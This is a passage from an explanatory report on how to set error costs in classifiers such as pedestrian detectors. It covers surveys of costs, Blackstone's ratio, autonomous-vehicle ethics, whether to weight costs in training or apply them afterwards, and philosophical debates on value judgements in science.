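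This is because the outsiders also gave higher costs to the opposite mistake, labelling something else as a person. Only the relative sizes of the costs affect a decision, so multiplying every entry in a cost matrix by ten doesn't change any decisions. Suppose one respondent puts the cost of missing a person at 100,000 and the cost of falsely detecting one at 1,000. The ratio is 100, which gives a decision threshold of about 1%. A second respondent, more worried about both mistakes, answers 300,000 and 10,000. The ratio falls to 30, and the threshold rises to about 3%. The higher precision of the outsiders' network fits this explanation.

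The survey's design made it easy to misjudge how much worse one mistake is than another. Each question asked how bad it would be to overlook the highlighted object, so respondents rated a missed pedestrian in one picture and a stretch of road mislabelled as a person in another. They never had to compare the two mistakes, although the classification decision depends on that comparison.

The passengers' costs were also very different from the "egoistic" matrix that Chan and colleagues invented in 2019. With that matrix, the classifier detected only 70% of person pixels in the street region. For every 1,000 pixels that show a person, using the passengers' costs instead of equal costs avoids 28 misses and adds about 44 false person pixels. This is an improvement if missing a person pixel is more than 1.6 times as bad as falsely detecting one, and hardly anyone would dispute that it is.

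Counting whole people, the system used with the passengers' costs detected 211 people within 46.5 metres whom it missed with the equal-cost rule. The paper gives the total within that distance as 2,394, but its percentages fit a total of about 3,940. On the larger total, the system missed 18.9% of people with the equal-cost rule, 15.4% with the outsiders' costs and 13.5% with the passengers' costs. Within 20.6 metres the groups barely differed, with 82 and 77 misses among 817 people. A real car also has other sensors and a route planner that can make up for some of these errors.

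The paper is also inconsistent about mean overlap. For each class, this measure is the number of pixels the network correctly assigns to the class, divided by the number that either belong to the class or receive its label. The results are then averaged over the classes. In the text, the outsiders have the best score of any survey group, 82.3%, but in the results table the passengers have that score and the outsiders have 81.1%. The table is probably right, since it also shows higher average recall and precision for the passengers. The equal-cost rule scored higher, at 90.0%, as expected on a measure that ignores how much each mistake matters.

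Many respondents found the task hard. The 412 who rated its difficulty gave it an average of 3.04 out of 5, where 3 meant "challenging". One wrote, "I struggled to empathize with an AI", and another would have preferred school grades to a scale that ran to a million. The researchers had chosen that scale to suit the network, whose labels change only gradually even when the costs change by factors of ten. The task was harder still for the outsiders, who saw the same pictures taken from the car, with only a line of text telling them to imagine standing outside it. The researchers neither recommend using the figures nor advise against it. They suggest that future surveys show people the consequences of their answers, for example by mapping the pedestrians the car would miss.

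### Asking for the threshold

Medicine has a simpler way to find out how people weigh two mistakes. A doctor who is unsure whether a patient is ill must weigh the harm of treating a healthy person against the benefit of treating a sick one. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a formula for this in the 1970s. It works like the threshold formula for braking, with the harm of treating a healthy person as the cost of a false positive and the benefit a sick person loses by going untreated as the cost of a miss. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (DeKay, 1996) applies the same reasoning to courts.

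A researcher can ask a doctor how probable an illness would have to be before the doctor would treat it, instead of asking for figures on the harm and benefit of treatment. An answer of 10% implies that the benefit is nine times the harm. The survey could similarly have asked how probable it must be that a person is ahead before the car should brake. This question gives the ratio directly, so people can't obscure their greater concern for pedestrians by rating every outcome as terrible.

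The method has its own problems. Few people have a feel for the difference between thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, yet the first implies a cost ratio of 99 and the second a ratio of 999. The doctor's threshold may also differ from the patient's. A surgeon who has seen many untreated cancers may accept side effects that the patient would not.

### Blackstone's ratio

The best-known figure for how much worse one mistake is than another comes from criminal law. In the 1760s the English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". If this means a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, the threshold formula gives 10 ÷ (10 + 1), or about 91%, and a jury should convict only if the probability of guilt is higher than that.

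DeKay shows that Blackstone's maxim describes how many mistakes of each kind there will be, although many lawyers have read it as a cost ratio, which compares how bad the mistakes are. A threshold of 91% need not produce ten false acquittals for every false conviction, because the result depends on how many defendants are guilty and how well the evidence separates them from the innocent.

Two hypothetical courts each try 1,000 people and apply the 91% threshold perfectly. In both courts, the evidence against each defendant is either strong (a 95% probability of guilt) or weak (a 50% probability).

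| | Strong cases | Weak cases | Innocent people convicted | Guilty people acquitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court A | 980 | 20 | 49 | 10 |
| Court B | 100 | 900 | 5 | 450 |

Court A convicts almost five innocent people for every guilty person it acquits, while Court B acquits 90 guilty people for every innocent person it convicts, yet both apply the threshold correctly. DeKay concludes that there is nothing wrong with basing a threshold on costs, but that it is a mistake to aim for a particular ratio of errors. The same is true of a pedestrian detector, where the number of needless stops for each missed person depends on how busy the road is.

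It would be hard to check whether a court meets Blackstone's ratio. Laudan (2015), in *When the 'Not-Guilty' Falsely Pass for Innocent*, points out that researchers have published more than two dozen studies of false convictions but almost no well-designed studies of how often false acquittals happen.

Other scholars object to taking the number literally. *Benefits of Error in Criminal Justice* says that nobody wants a quota of ten acquitted criminals for each innocent person convicted, and that the maxim expresses a general preference. *n Guilty Men*, a history of the idea, describes a long controversy over the right number. It opens with Abraham bargaining with God over how many righteous people would be enough to spare a city.

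Scholars also disagree about whether the preference should be so strong. In *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice* (2015), Epps argues that the principle became prominent partly because death was once the only penalty for many crimes, and that this history does not give it a compelling justification today. *Punishing the Guilty, Not Punishing the Innocent* argues that a ten-to-one ratio is untenable on the standard accounts of the purpose of punishment, because a system that convicts too few serious offenders also exposes people to harm. A ratio that compares only guilty and innocent defendants leaves out the future victims of a wrongly acquitted murderer.

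Most Americans do not seem to share Blackstone's view. Garrett and Mitchell (2023), in *Error Aversions and Due Process*, asked more than 12,000 people whether convicting an innocent person or failing to convict a guilty one does more harm to society. The two errors were equally bad according to 61%, while 25% said convicting the innocent is worse and 14% said failing to convict the guilty is worse. Taken literally, the majority's answer is the equal-cost rule, which would convict anyone who is more likely guilty than not, though probably few of them would accept that if someone spelled it out.

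Earlier surveys had given a very different impression. In the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, 74% of those who chose between the two mistakes said convicting the innocent was worse. The survey does not offer "equally bad" as an answer, although many respondents declined to choose. Public support for Blackstone's principle therefore depends heavily on which answers a survey offers.

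These attitudes appear to affect verdicts too, so if the law leaves the threshold for conviction to each juror, it will vary between them. In one of Garrett and Mitchell's examples, people judged the same evidence in a mock case, and 58% of those who most wanted to avoid false acquittals voted to convict, compared with 25% of those who most wanted to avoid false convictions.

### The presumption of civilian status

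The law of war, by contrast, establishes which way to err but gives no number. Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires soldiers to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether they are one. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law restates the rule without specifying how much doubt is enough.

The treaty clearly excludes the equal-cost rule, because a targeting system that labelled someone a fighter at a probability of 51% would be acting despite a great deal of doubt. But if any doubt were enough to prevent this, the threshold would be 100%, and no system that works with probabilities could ever apply the label. A later section discusses absolute prohibitions of this kind. The treaty doesn't set a threshold between these extremes, so whoever applies it has to choose one.

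The presumption does counteract an army's tendency to score errors from its own standpoint, though. An army's own soldiers may die if it mistakes a fighter for a civilian, while most of the harm from the opposite mistake falls on other people. An army that counted only its own losses would therefore set the threshold for treating someone as a fighter far too low. The treaty raises that threshold on behalf of people who have no say in the army's decisions.

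### Voters and buyers

People's answers also depend on whether they are judging a rule for everyone or choosing a product for themselves. For *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan ran six online surveys of Americans in 2015. In one, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a self-driving car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian.

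The participants were less keen to own a car that would sacrifice its passengers to save more people. One survey asked them to imagine riding with a family member and to rate from 1 to 100 how likely they were to buy each kind of car. The median was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that minimised deaths. Another survey asked them to divide 100 points between types of car. The car that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points when participants judged which cars were right for other people to have, but 33 when they judged which they would buy.

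The participants also opposed a government requirement that every car minimise deaths. They rated their chance of buying a car under such a rule at 21, compared with 59 without it. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that regulation could therefore lead to more deaths if it delays cars that would prevent many ordinary crashes. That argument depends on what people said about cars that none of them could buy in 2015, and Bonnefon and colleagues say that these attitudes might not last.

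Later experiments have also found that people tend to protect whichever person they are told to imagine themselves as, whether the passenger or the pedestrian.

Critics of this kind of research mostly object to the dilemmas. The largest such project, the Moral Machine experiment, collected 40 million decisions from 2.3 million people about whom a car should kill when it can't avoid killing someone. It reported preferences for sparing the young over the old and people of high status over others. But Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, note that it offered only two choices, each killing a different victim. When other researchers added the option of ignoring personal characteristics, most people preferred it. As with Blackstone's ratio, leaving an answer off the questionnaire had made people appear to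 hold a preference that many do not. In their own study, Paulo and colleagues found that the most popular way to be impartial was to have the car stay on its course, ahead of choosing at random.

The dilemmas also assume that the car knows who will die. In ordinary traffic it deals with small probabilities, and it shifts risk between people whenever it chooses how much room to leave a cyclist. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) used interactive pictures of everyday traffic to ask people how a car should distribute such risks. Horasis' *The ethics of autonomous driving*, which describes the pair's research, reports that ordinary road users were willing to accept a higher risk of collision, even for themselves, so that a crash would involve fewer people.

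The sacrifice may also be much smaller than the dilemmas suggest. In the simulations in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026), a car that included other road users' risks in its planning greatly reduced those risks while slightly increasing its own. Buyers who reject a car that would kill them to save ten strangers might well accept one that is slightly more dangerous to ride in. Bonnefon and colleagues did not ask about such a car in any of their surveys.

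### Choosing who decides

Engineers set the costs whenever nobody else does, because a network that outputs its most probable label already uses the equal-cost rule. They understand what changing the cost matrix will do, which most of the survey's respondents did not. But they cannot determine from technical knowledge how many needless stops are worth one injury, and the people affected have no way to hold them accountable.

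Car manufacturers have better information than anyone about how often false alarms happen and what they cost. They also have the strongest incentive to score errors from their own standpoint, since a needless stop annoys a customer while a collision mostly harms someone who isn't a customer. The industry section of *What should AI see?* presents surveys as a possible way for manufacturers to learn what society expects. It adds that manufacturers would have to derive safety requirements from the behaviour of the whole car.

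Some writers would leave the decision to the person in the car. *What should AI see?* describes how the philosopher Jason Millar compares this decision to medical decisions at the end of life. A doctor needs the patient's informed consent, and Millar thinks an engineer should not make such a personal choice for a passenger either. The comparison works badly when third parties are at risk, because a patient who refuses treatment mostly risks their own life, while a passenger who chooses a self-protective setting transfers risk to people who never agreed to it. Goodall, in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020), argues that the risk a road user bears should depend on their vulnerability, whether they took the risk voluntarily and whether they consented. By all three criteria, a pedestrian has a stronger claim to protection than someone who chose to ride in the car.

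Bonnefon and colleagues name consumers, manufacturers and governments as the groups that might decide. That list includes people outside the car only insofar as governments represent them. Asking them directly seems fairer, but the survey of street photographs shows that it isn't enough. The outsiders wanted more protection for people on the street, but their answers led to less than the passengers' figures would have given, because the survey never showed the outsiders what their answers would do.

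Surveys of the general public would include both groups. Behavioral Scientist's *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)* recommends large online studies in addition to opinion polls and public comment periods. That is a reasonable role for them, but they are a poor substitute for a decision because an average can hide a minority that bears most of the harm, such as wheelchair users whom a detector often misses, and because answers change with the wording of the questions.

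Only regulators have both the authority to bind every manufacturer and a duty to everyone on the road. So far, they and their advisers have mostly avoided giving figures. The German ethics commission's 2017 rules say that cars should pose "as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users". *What should AI see?* objects that this treats a trade-off as something to minimise, and that a car that never moves would satisfy it best. An expert group appointed by the European Commission allowed cars to behave differently around vulnerable groups, such as cyclists, to correct existing inequalities in who gets hurt, but left the details to further discussion with the public.

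A regulator should probably set a minimum ratio of the cost of a miss to the cost of a false alarm. It would first ask people inside and outside the car to compare the two mistakes directly, and show them the results. Engineers would then work out the threshold for each detector and publish its recall and precision. A manufacturer could argue that the ratio is too high because needless stops cause crashes, but it would have to release its records of those crashes to prove it.

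## Should the costs enter training or the decision afterwards?

Engineers can apply a chosen cost ratio during training or afterwards. During training, they can make an error on a picture of a person add 99 times as much to the loss as the same error on a picture of empty road. Alternatively, they can train the network in the usual way and then apply the ratio to its probabilities, as Chan and colleagues did with their altruistic and egoistic matrices. In theory, both methods lead to the same decisions. Experiments are divided, but the most direct comparison so far favours adjusting afterwards, even though building the costs in makes the training reflect what people care about.

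### Two ways to get a 1% threshold

Weighted training multiplies the loss on each example by a weight for its class. If a network gives "person" a probability of only 20% on a picture of a person, a class weight of 99 for people raises the loss from 1.61 to about 159, while the loss on pictures of empty road stays the same. Each picture of a person therefore has 99 times as much influence on the network's settings during training as it would without the weight.

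Resampling instead changes the set of training pictures. An engineer can duplicate pictures of people or delete some of the pictures of empty road. Duplication adds computing time, and deletion discards information.

Elkan proved how far to go. Let t be the threshold the engineer wants and t₀ the threshold that the finished classifier will apply. The engineer should multiply the number of negative examples, here the empty roads, by

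(t ÷ (1 − t)) × ((1 − t₀) ÷ t₀)

A classifier that picks the more probable of two labels has a t₀ of 50%, so the second fraction is 1. For a target of 1%, the first fraction is 1/99, so the engineer should keep one empty-road picture in 99. Elkan states the rule for the common class because pictures of the rare class are usually too valuable to delete.

Suppose 10,000 training pictures contain the same kind of dim shape at the roadside, and the shape is a person in 100 of them, so the true probability is 1%. Deleting 98 of every 99 empty-road pictures leaves 100 people and 100 empty roads, and a classifier trained on those should give the shape a 50% chance of being a person. If the car brakes whenever the classifier's estimate is above 50%, it will brake for anything with a true probability above 1%. A classifier trained on all 10,000 pictures should give the shape 1%, and the engineer can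 get the same braking decisions by lowering the threshold from 50% to 1%.

The word "should" assumes an ideal learner, one that finds the true probabilities in whatever data it receives. *Surrogate Losses and Regret Bounds for Cost-Sensitive Classification with Example-Dependent Costs* (Scott, 2011) proves a guarantee of this kind for weighted training. For many common losses, as the weighted loss approaches its minimum, so does the expected cost of the classifier's mistakes. The proof also covers costs that differ from case to case. One of Scott's examples is a charity that spends 32 cents on each letter asking for money. Writing to someone who gives nothing wastes 32 cents, while failing to write to someone who would have given $20 loses $19.68.

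But "lowest possible" here means the lowest that any conceivable classifier could reach, averaged over every case that might come up. Real networks have a limited number of parameters and learn from a limited number of examples, and training may stop well short of the best solution. The theorems don't establish which method gets closer to the minimum under those conditions.

Elkan himself doubted that rebalancing the data achieved much with the methods of 2001. A naive Bayes classifier builds a separate description of each class, so changing the number of examples changes only its estimate of the base rate. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of questions, which tend to be nearly the same whatever the balance. The usual way of trimming these trees, however, is very sensitive to the balance and can reduce a tree to a single answer when one class is rare. Elkan therefore recommended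 training on the data as they are and applying the costs to the estimated probabilities.

That method also has practical advantages. If a regulator changes the ratio from 99 to 50, the engineer changes one number instead of training a new network. The outputs also remain estimates of real probabilities, whereas a heavily weighted network produces inflated ones that the engineer must convert back. A single class weight for people applies equally whether the network mistakes a person for a wall or for empty road, although Autor and colleagues describe a more general weighted loss that can treat these errors differently.

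### Chest X-rays, cats and maple trees

In November 2025, Autor and colleagues, a group of economists, tested both methods on two well-known tasks. For the first, they trained a 121-layer network to diagnose disease from chest X-rays, each labelled with one disease or with "no finding". They used 70% of the 91,324 images for training and 20% for testing. For the second, they used a vision transformer, a newer type of network, to sort the small photographs in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections with 10 and 100 classes. Others had already trained this network on a much larger collection.

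In most of the comparisons, the team weighted one class 99 times as heavily as any other. For the X-rays, that class was pneumonia, cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) or infiltration (a shadow where something denser than air has filled part of the lung). For the photographs, it was the hardest class, which was cats in one collection and maple trees in the other. In one other comparison, the team weighted every X-ray label by its rarity. They ran each version five times because chance in training makes the results vary.

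One set of networks trained with the weights. The other set trained without them, and the team then applied the weights to the finished probabilities. They scored both sets in two ways. The weighted loss measures how good the probabilities are, and it is the very quantity that weighted training tries to minimise. Classification utility looks only at the final labels, and gives 99 times as much credit for a correct label in the emphasised class. These are the averages over five runs:

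| Emphasised class | Loss: weighted training | Loss: adjusted afterwards | Utility: weighted training | Utility: adjusted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| All X-ray labels, by rarity | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
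| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Adjusting the decision after training gave a lower average loss than weighted training in every row, even though weighted training is meant to minimize that loss. In every row except infiltration, the worst run with adjustment also beat the best run with weighted training. For pneumonia, those losses were 0.755 and 0.796.

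The gains in utility are much smaller. The gain was about 6% for pneumonia and 0.1% for cats, and there was none for cardiomegaly or infiltration. Better probabilities often leave the label unchanged. If a patient's true risk is 30% and the treatment threshold is 1%, estimates of 20% and 30% both lead to treatment. The pneumonia result is also uncertain, because only about 0.3% of the X-rays show pneumonia. That is roughly 55 in the test set, so a handful of patients could account for much of the difference.

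The team used each run's best result on the test images. This makes both methods look better than they would in practice, where engineers normally have to decide when to stop training without seeing the test results. It probably doesn't favour either method, because for pneumonia, adjusting the decision afterwards gave the lower loss after every pass through the training images.

An engineer who removes class weights without adjusting the probabilities afterwards will end up with the equal-cost rule and a worse detector than before. In the pneumonia task, weighted training did significantly better than unweighted training without any adjustment.

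The comparison also gives little evidence about systems with only two options. Three members of the team had earlier studied pneumonia as a yes-or-no question and found a small effect in the same direction. They suspect that the damage grows with the number of classes. If so, it would be smaller for a simple alarm than for a car that must tell people from cyclists, walls and road.

### How weights could weaken learning

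Autor and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing between learning to tell cases apart and learning what to report about each one. They argue that cost weights in training correct what the network reports but reduce the reward for learning to tell cases apart.

Suppose that the network has learned that some image belongs to class y with probability q_y, and that class y has weight w_y. The output that minimises the weighted loss is

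p_y = (w_y × q_y) ÷ Σⱼ (w_j × q_j)

where the sum runs over all the classes. With two classes and a weight of 99 on pneumonia, a true probability of 5% gives (99 × 0.05) ÷ (99 × 0.05 + 0.95), or about 84%. Other values work out as follows:

| True probability | Best output, equal weights | Best output, 99-to-1 weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 9% |
| 1% | 1% | 50% |
| 5% | 5% | 84% |
| 20% | 20% | 96% |
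| 80% | 80% | 99.7% |

With 99-to-1 weights, a true probability of 1% becomes an output of 50%, so choosing the likelier label applies the right threshold. But the best output hardly changes as the true probability rises above about 5%. Suppose the network gives every patient in a group a 20% probability of pneumonia, and could learn to separate them into halves at 5% and 35%. Its outputs would move from 20% to 5% and 35% with equal weights, but from 96% to 84% and 98% with 99-to-1 weights. If each pair of weights adds up to one, as in the team's two-class illustration, the split lowers the average loss by 0.039 with equal weights and by only 0.0046 with 99-to-1 weights.

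An engineer might try to compensate by multiplying all the weights by eight. Autor and colleagues reply that the engineer would then have to shrink the training steps to keep the arithmetic stable, which would cancel the increase. They are probably right, but this also weakens their explanation. If the overall scale makes no difference, only the relative rewards for learning different things matter. The split reduces the group's initial loss by nearly the same proportion in both cases, 15% with equal weights and 14% with 99-to-1 weights.

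The weights do change how much each distinction lowers the loss. Splitting patients at 50% into halves at 20% and 80% lowers the loss 2.5 times as much as the split above with equal weights, but slightly less than that split with 99-to-1 weights. For a doctor who treats everyone above 1%, this looks like an improvement, because patients at 20% and 80% get the same treatment anyway. So the formula shows that weighting changes what the network learns, but not why the result should be worse. Perhaps the visual clues that separate 20% from 80% also help to separate 0.5% from 2%, and the network fails to learn them for the doubtful cases because weighting reduces how much they lower the loss in the clear ones. The experiments measured only the final scores, so they cannot test this explanation.

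Some of the trouble in the X-ray task may also come from putting heavy weight on very few examples, which the next section discusses. That cannot be the whole explanation, because weighted training also did worse on CIFAR, which has the same number of pictures in every class.

Autor and colleagues note, however, that weighting can increase the reward for learning at very low and very high probabilities. In the table, a rise in probability from 0.1% to 1% moves the weighted output by 41 percentage points and the unweighted one by less than one. They say weighted training might provide the best incentives where early learning is very easy, so that the network quickly pushes most cases to the extremes. Pedestrian detection might be such a problem, since most of a street photograph obviously isn't a person. But their results give this idea little support. The network was right about nearly all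 the CIFAR-10 pictures, and adjusting afterwards still gave a 27% lower loss than weighted training.

### Weights that fade

Earlier research had found that class weights can also stop working altogether. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test pictures the networks labelled as dogs, but this effect had vanished after 1,000 passes through the data. On an average test picture, 82% of the differently weighted networks agreed on the label. Agreement was no higher, at 78%, among networks that differed only in their random starting point.

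This happens when a network is large enough to label every training picture correctly. Weights matter when a classifier has to make some mistakes, because they influence which kind it makes. A network that makes no mistakes in training can keep lowering the loss on both cats and dogs by making all its scores more extreme, and the boundary between the classes ends up depending on where the nearest pictures lie instead of on how much each one counts. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later gave a mathematical account of the effect in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

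The effect of the weights fades slowly. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a language network, the most heavily weighted versions needed more than 100 passes to settle, while engineers usually stop after three or four. L2 regularisation, a common technique that penalises large settings, also preserved some of the effect. In ordinary practice, then, the weights still have an effect, but its size depends on when training stops and how strong the penalty is. An engineer who asks for 99 to 1 may get an effective ratio anywhere between that and 1 to 1, and would have to test the finished detector to find out which.

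The results of Autor and colleagues are consistent with weights fading during training. In their pneumonia task, both methods did best within the first ten passes, when weights still have an effect, and the weights made the predictions worse. If the weights had faded completely, the network would still have needed an adjustment after training.

Adjusting the decision afterwards can work poorly in large networks because it relies on calibrated probabilities. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, warn that the outputs of neural networks are often uncalibrated. One remedy is temperature scaling, which divides all of a network's raw scores by the same number before turning them into probabilities. An engineer can choose that number using images the network has not trained on.

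Menon and colleagues also studied a way to build the adjustment into training without class weights. Adding a constant to a label's raw score, or logit, multiplies its odds against every other label. Adding 4.6, the natural logarithm of 99, to the score for "person" therefore has the same effect as a 99-to-1 adjustment of the probabilities. They wanted to help rare classes, so they based the constants on how common each class is, but they note that the method could also handle different costs. The engineer can add the constants to the finished scores, or build them into the loss so that the network learns to produce adjusted scores. Menon and colleagues argue that the second version requires a wider gap between the scores of a rare class and a common one, which ordinary class weights do not.

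They averaged the error rates of the individual classes. On photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist, the average was 38.7% with no adjustment, 34.0% with the adjustment made afterwards and 33.6% with it built into training. On a version of CIFAR-100, the figures were 61.6%, 58.2% and 56.1%. Building it in was slightly better on all four collections they tried. But when they varied the size of the constants and kept the best result, adjusting afterwards was clearly better on a version of CIFAR-10, with 19.1% error against 22.3%. This comparison favoured adjusting afterwards, because the built-in version kept its standard constants. The choice of method made less difference than whether there was any correction.

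Doing both can apply the same correction twice. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) combined logit adjustment with resampling on a version of CIFAR-100. Accuracy on the rarest classes rose from 26.1% with logit adjustment alone to 31.4% with both, but accuracy on the most common classes fell from 62.4% to 48.7%, and overall accuracy fell from 47.2% to 45.0%. That trade-off could be worthwhile if the rare classes matter much more, but then the engineer should make it explicitly by setting a higher cost for errors on them. A better approach is to measure what training has left uncorrected and adjust only for that. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) applied a correction of this kind to networks that earlier researchers had already trained with rare classes in mind, and accuracy rose by 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points.

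### When training weights help

Weighting errors by cost during training has the clearest benefit in small models. If a model can only draw a straight line between two classes and the true boundary is curved, it will misclassify some cases, and the weights determine which ones. Moving the threshold afterwards shifts the line but cannot change its angle. This limit may affect a cheap camera with a small chip but not a large network with plenty of training data.

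Large networks can also benefit when engineers retrain only the last layer, a common way to adapt them to a new task. The last layer has few settings, so it often cannot separate the new examples perfectly, and weights keep their effect. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, worked out how large they should be if the aim is to make the error rates of two classes equal. The traditional answer is r, the number of common examples for each rare one. For an idealised kind of data, they found that the right weight is

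r + (r − 1) × d ÷ (2m − d)

where m is the rare class's share of the examples and d is the number of inputs to the last layer divided by the number of examples. If the rare class makes up 20% of the examples and there are five examples for each input, then r is 4, d is 0.2 and the right weight is 7. With unlimited examples d shrinks to zero and the traditional answer is correct. If d reaches twice the rare class's share, no weight is large enough. Tests on photographs of faces showed the same pattern, with smaller training sets needing larger weights. So a weight equal to the intended ratio can be too small even where weights work, which is another reason to test the finished detector.

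A detector that works in stages must account for the costs in its early stages. Suppose the first stage scores 10,000 regions of an image and passes the best 300 to a second stage, which decides what they contain. If a child behind a parked van ranks 400th, the second stage never examines the child, so changing its threshold can't help. The engineer can weight the first stage's training so that people rank higher. Passing on more regions, which amounts to lowering an early threshold, would also help, but it takes computing time that a moving car may not have.

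Engineers can also use the costs to choose a classifier's settings. *Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints* (2026) studied systems that can flag only a limited number of cases, for example because few people can check them. It tested a method that classifies each case from the k most similar past cases. Choosing k with the limit in mind worked better than choosing it for general accuracy and then moving the threshold to meet the limit. The same probably applies to other settings, such as when to stop training a network. An engineer could train several networks without weights, adjust each network's probabilities, and keep the one with the lowest expected cost on fresh data.

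The latest evidence does not consistently favour either method. In *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, Kang and Mussmann (2026) gave every example its own cost and compared several ways of using these costs in training. Weighting examples by cost reduced the cost of the classifier's mistakes by 14.5% on pictures of injured turkeys. It raised the cost by 6.6% on pictures of wild and cultivated plants, and made almost no difference on online comments and health records. A thresholding method based on Elkan's work did about as well as ordinary training overall. Weighting did help on the plant pictures when the researchers retrained the whole network instead of only its last step. They suggest that weights help when a network can predict from the input how much a mistake will cost. In artificial data built to have that property, weighting reduced the cost by 20%.

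For the comments and the turkeys, however, their costs depended on agreement among the people labelling the data rather than on harm, so a mistake cost more when the labellers had agreed and little when they had been split. That makes sense for borderline insults, but a half-hidden pedestrian is hard to label, and missing one can do serious harm. Kang and Mussmann warn that people could use such costs to excuse poor results on marginalised groups, if labellers disagree because few of them share the group's perspective.

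When a large network produces usable probabilities, it is therefore best to start by training it without weights, calibrating it and then applying the costs to its decisions. Weighted training is worth trying when the model is small, when an early stage discards candidates or when the product can output only a label.

### Rudner and Jeffrey

Philosophers of science had a similar argument about scientists in the 1950s. In "The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments" (1953), Richard Rudner argued that science cannot be free of values. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner compared the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. People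 would demand much stronger evidence for the first. In this report's terms, accepting a hypothesis means applying a decision threshold, and every threshold implies a cost ratio.

Richard Jeffrey replied in "Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses" (1956) that scientists need only report how probable each hypothesis is, without accepting or rejecting any. Other people can then combine those probabilities with their own values. He pointed out that a single hypothesis can serve many purposes. Whether to treat a batch of polio vaccine as free of live virus depends on whether it is for children or animals, so a scientist who simply accepts the hypothesis cannot suit both. Chan and colleagues' experiment takes this approach, combining one set of probabilities with three cost matrices.

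Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%, and must have judged the evidence for that hypothesis to be good enough. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of confidence in something is not the same as accepting a further hypothesis about it.

For an ideal learner, Jeffrey's division of labour works. The usual losses are "strictly proper", which means that reporting the true probabilities minimises them, whatever anyone's values are. But a real network cannot be accurate about everything, and the loss determines where it will be less accurate. Autor and colleagues cite 2005 work by Buja, Stuetzle and Shen showing that every proper loss is equivalent to a weighted sum of error costs over all possible thresholds. The logarithmic loss gives much more weight to thresholds near 0% and 100% than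 squared error does. An engineer who picks one of these losses is therefore judging, perhaps unknowingly, which decisions most need accurate probabilities.

Rudner was right that value judgements enter before anyone sets a threshold, since someone has to choose which labels exist, which pictures to collect and when to stop training. Jeffrey's advice is still the better guide to building a detector, because it keeps the largest judgement, how bad each mistake is, where other people can see and change it. A company that supplies only labels has made that judgement for all its customers and for everyone they use the detector on.

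### Labels that wrong people

Jeffrey's scheme assumes that mistakes do harm through what people do with the probabilities. But in the Google Photos case, the label "gorillas" itself harmed Jacky Alciné, even though nobody refused him a loan or arrested him because of it.

Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder go further in "Doxastic Wronging" (2019), arguing that a belief can wrong a person even if the believer never acts on it. Elsewhere, Basu discusses the case of John Hope Franklin, a Black historian who hosted a dinner at his club in Washington in 1995. A white woman took him for a member of staff and asked him to fetch her coat. Her guess may have been statistically good if nearly all the other Black people in the building worked there. Basu argues that the woman still wronged him by relating to him as a likely instance of his race. On this view, an accurate base rate does not excuse a classifier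 that uses race to guess someone's job.

Many philosophers reject the idea because they think beliefs should be judged only by the evidence for them. They would say that the woman wronged Franklin by how she spoke to him, or by jumping to a conclusion, rather than by the belief itself. It is also doubtful that an image classifier has beliefs. A 3% probability for "gorilla" that stays in a computer's memory for a millisecond does not seem to wrong anyone.

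Showing the label is different, because it is something a company does to a person. An engineer can treat "display this label" as an action with its own cost without settling the dispute about beliefs. The cost would depend on the label and the person in the picture, and it would count even if the user didn't mind the label. Own-standpoint scoring would tend to leave it out, since the person in the picture is often neither the user nor the operator.

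The two views differ on labels that are stored but never shown. Suppose a police database wrongly lists a teenager as a gang member and no officer ever opens the file. A cost matrix based on consequences includes only the risk that somebody will open it one day. If Basu and Schroeder's argument extends to records, the police have already wronged the teenager. The police would then have a reason not to store the label even if they could guarantee that nobody would read it.

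## What if the gravest errors are almost absent from the data?

A detector first has to learn what to look for, whether engineers apply unequal penalties for errors during training or afterwards. The most harmful mistakes often involve things that hardly appear in the training pictures, such as a person in a wheelchair crossing a dark road. Raising the penalty for missing that person gives the few existing pictures more influence, but the detector still has only those pictures to learn from.

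### Ten pictures with a weight of 1,000

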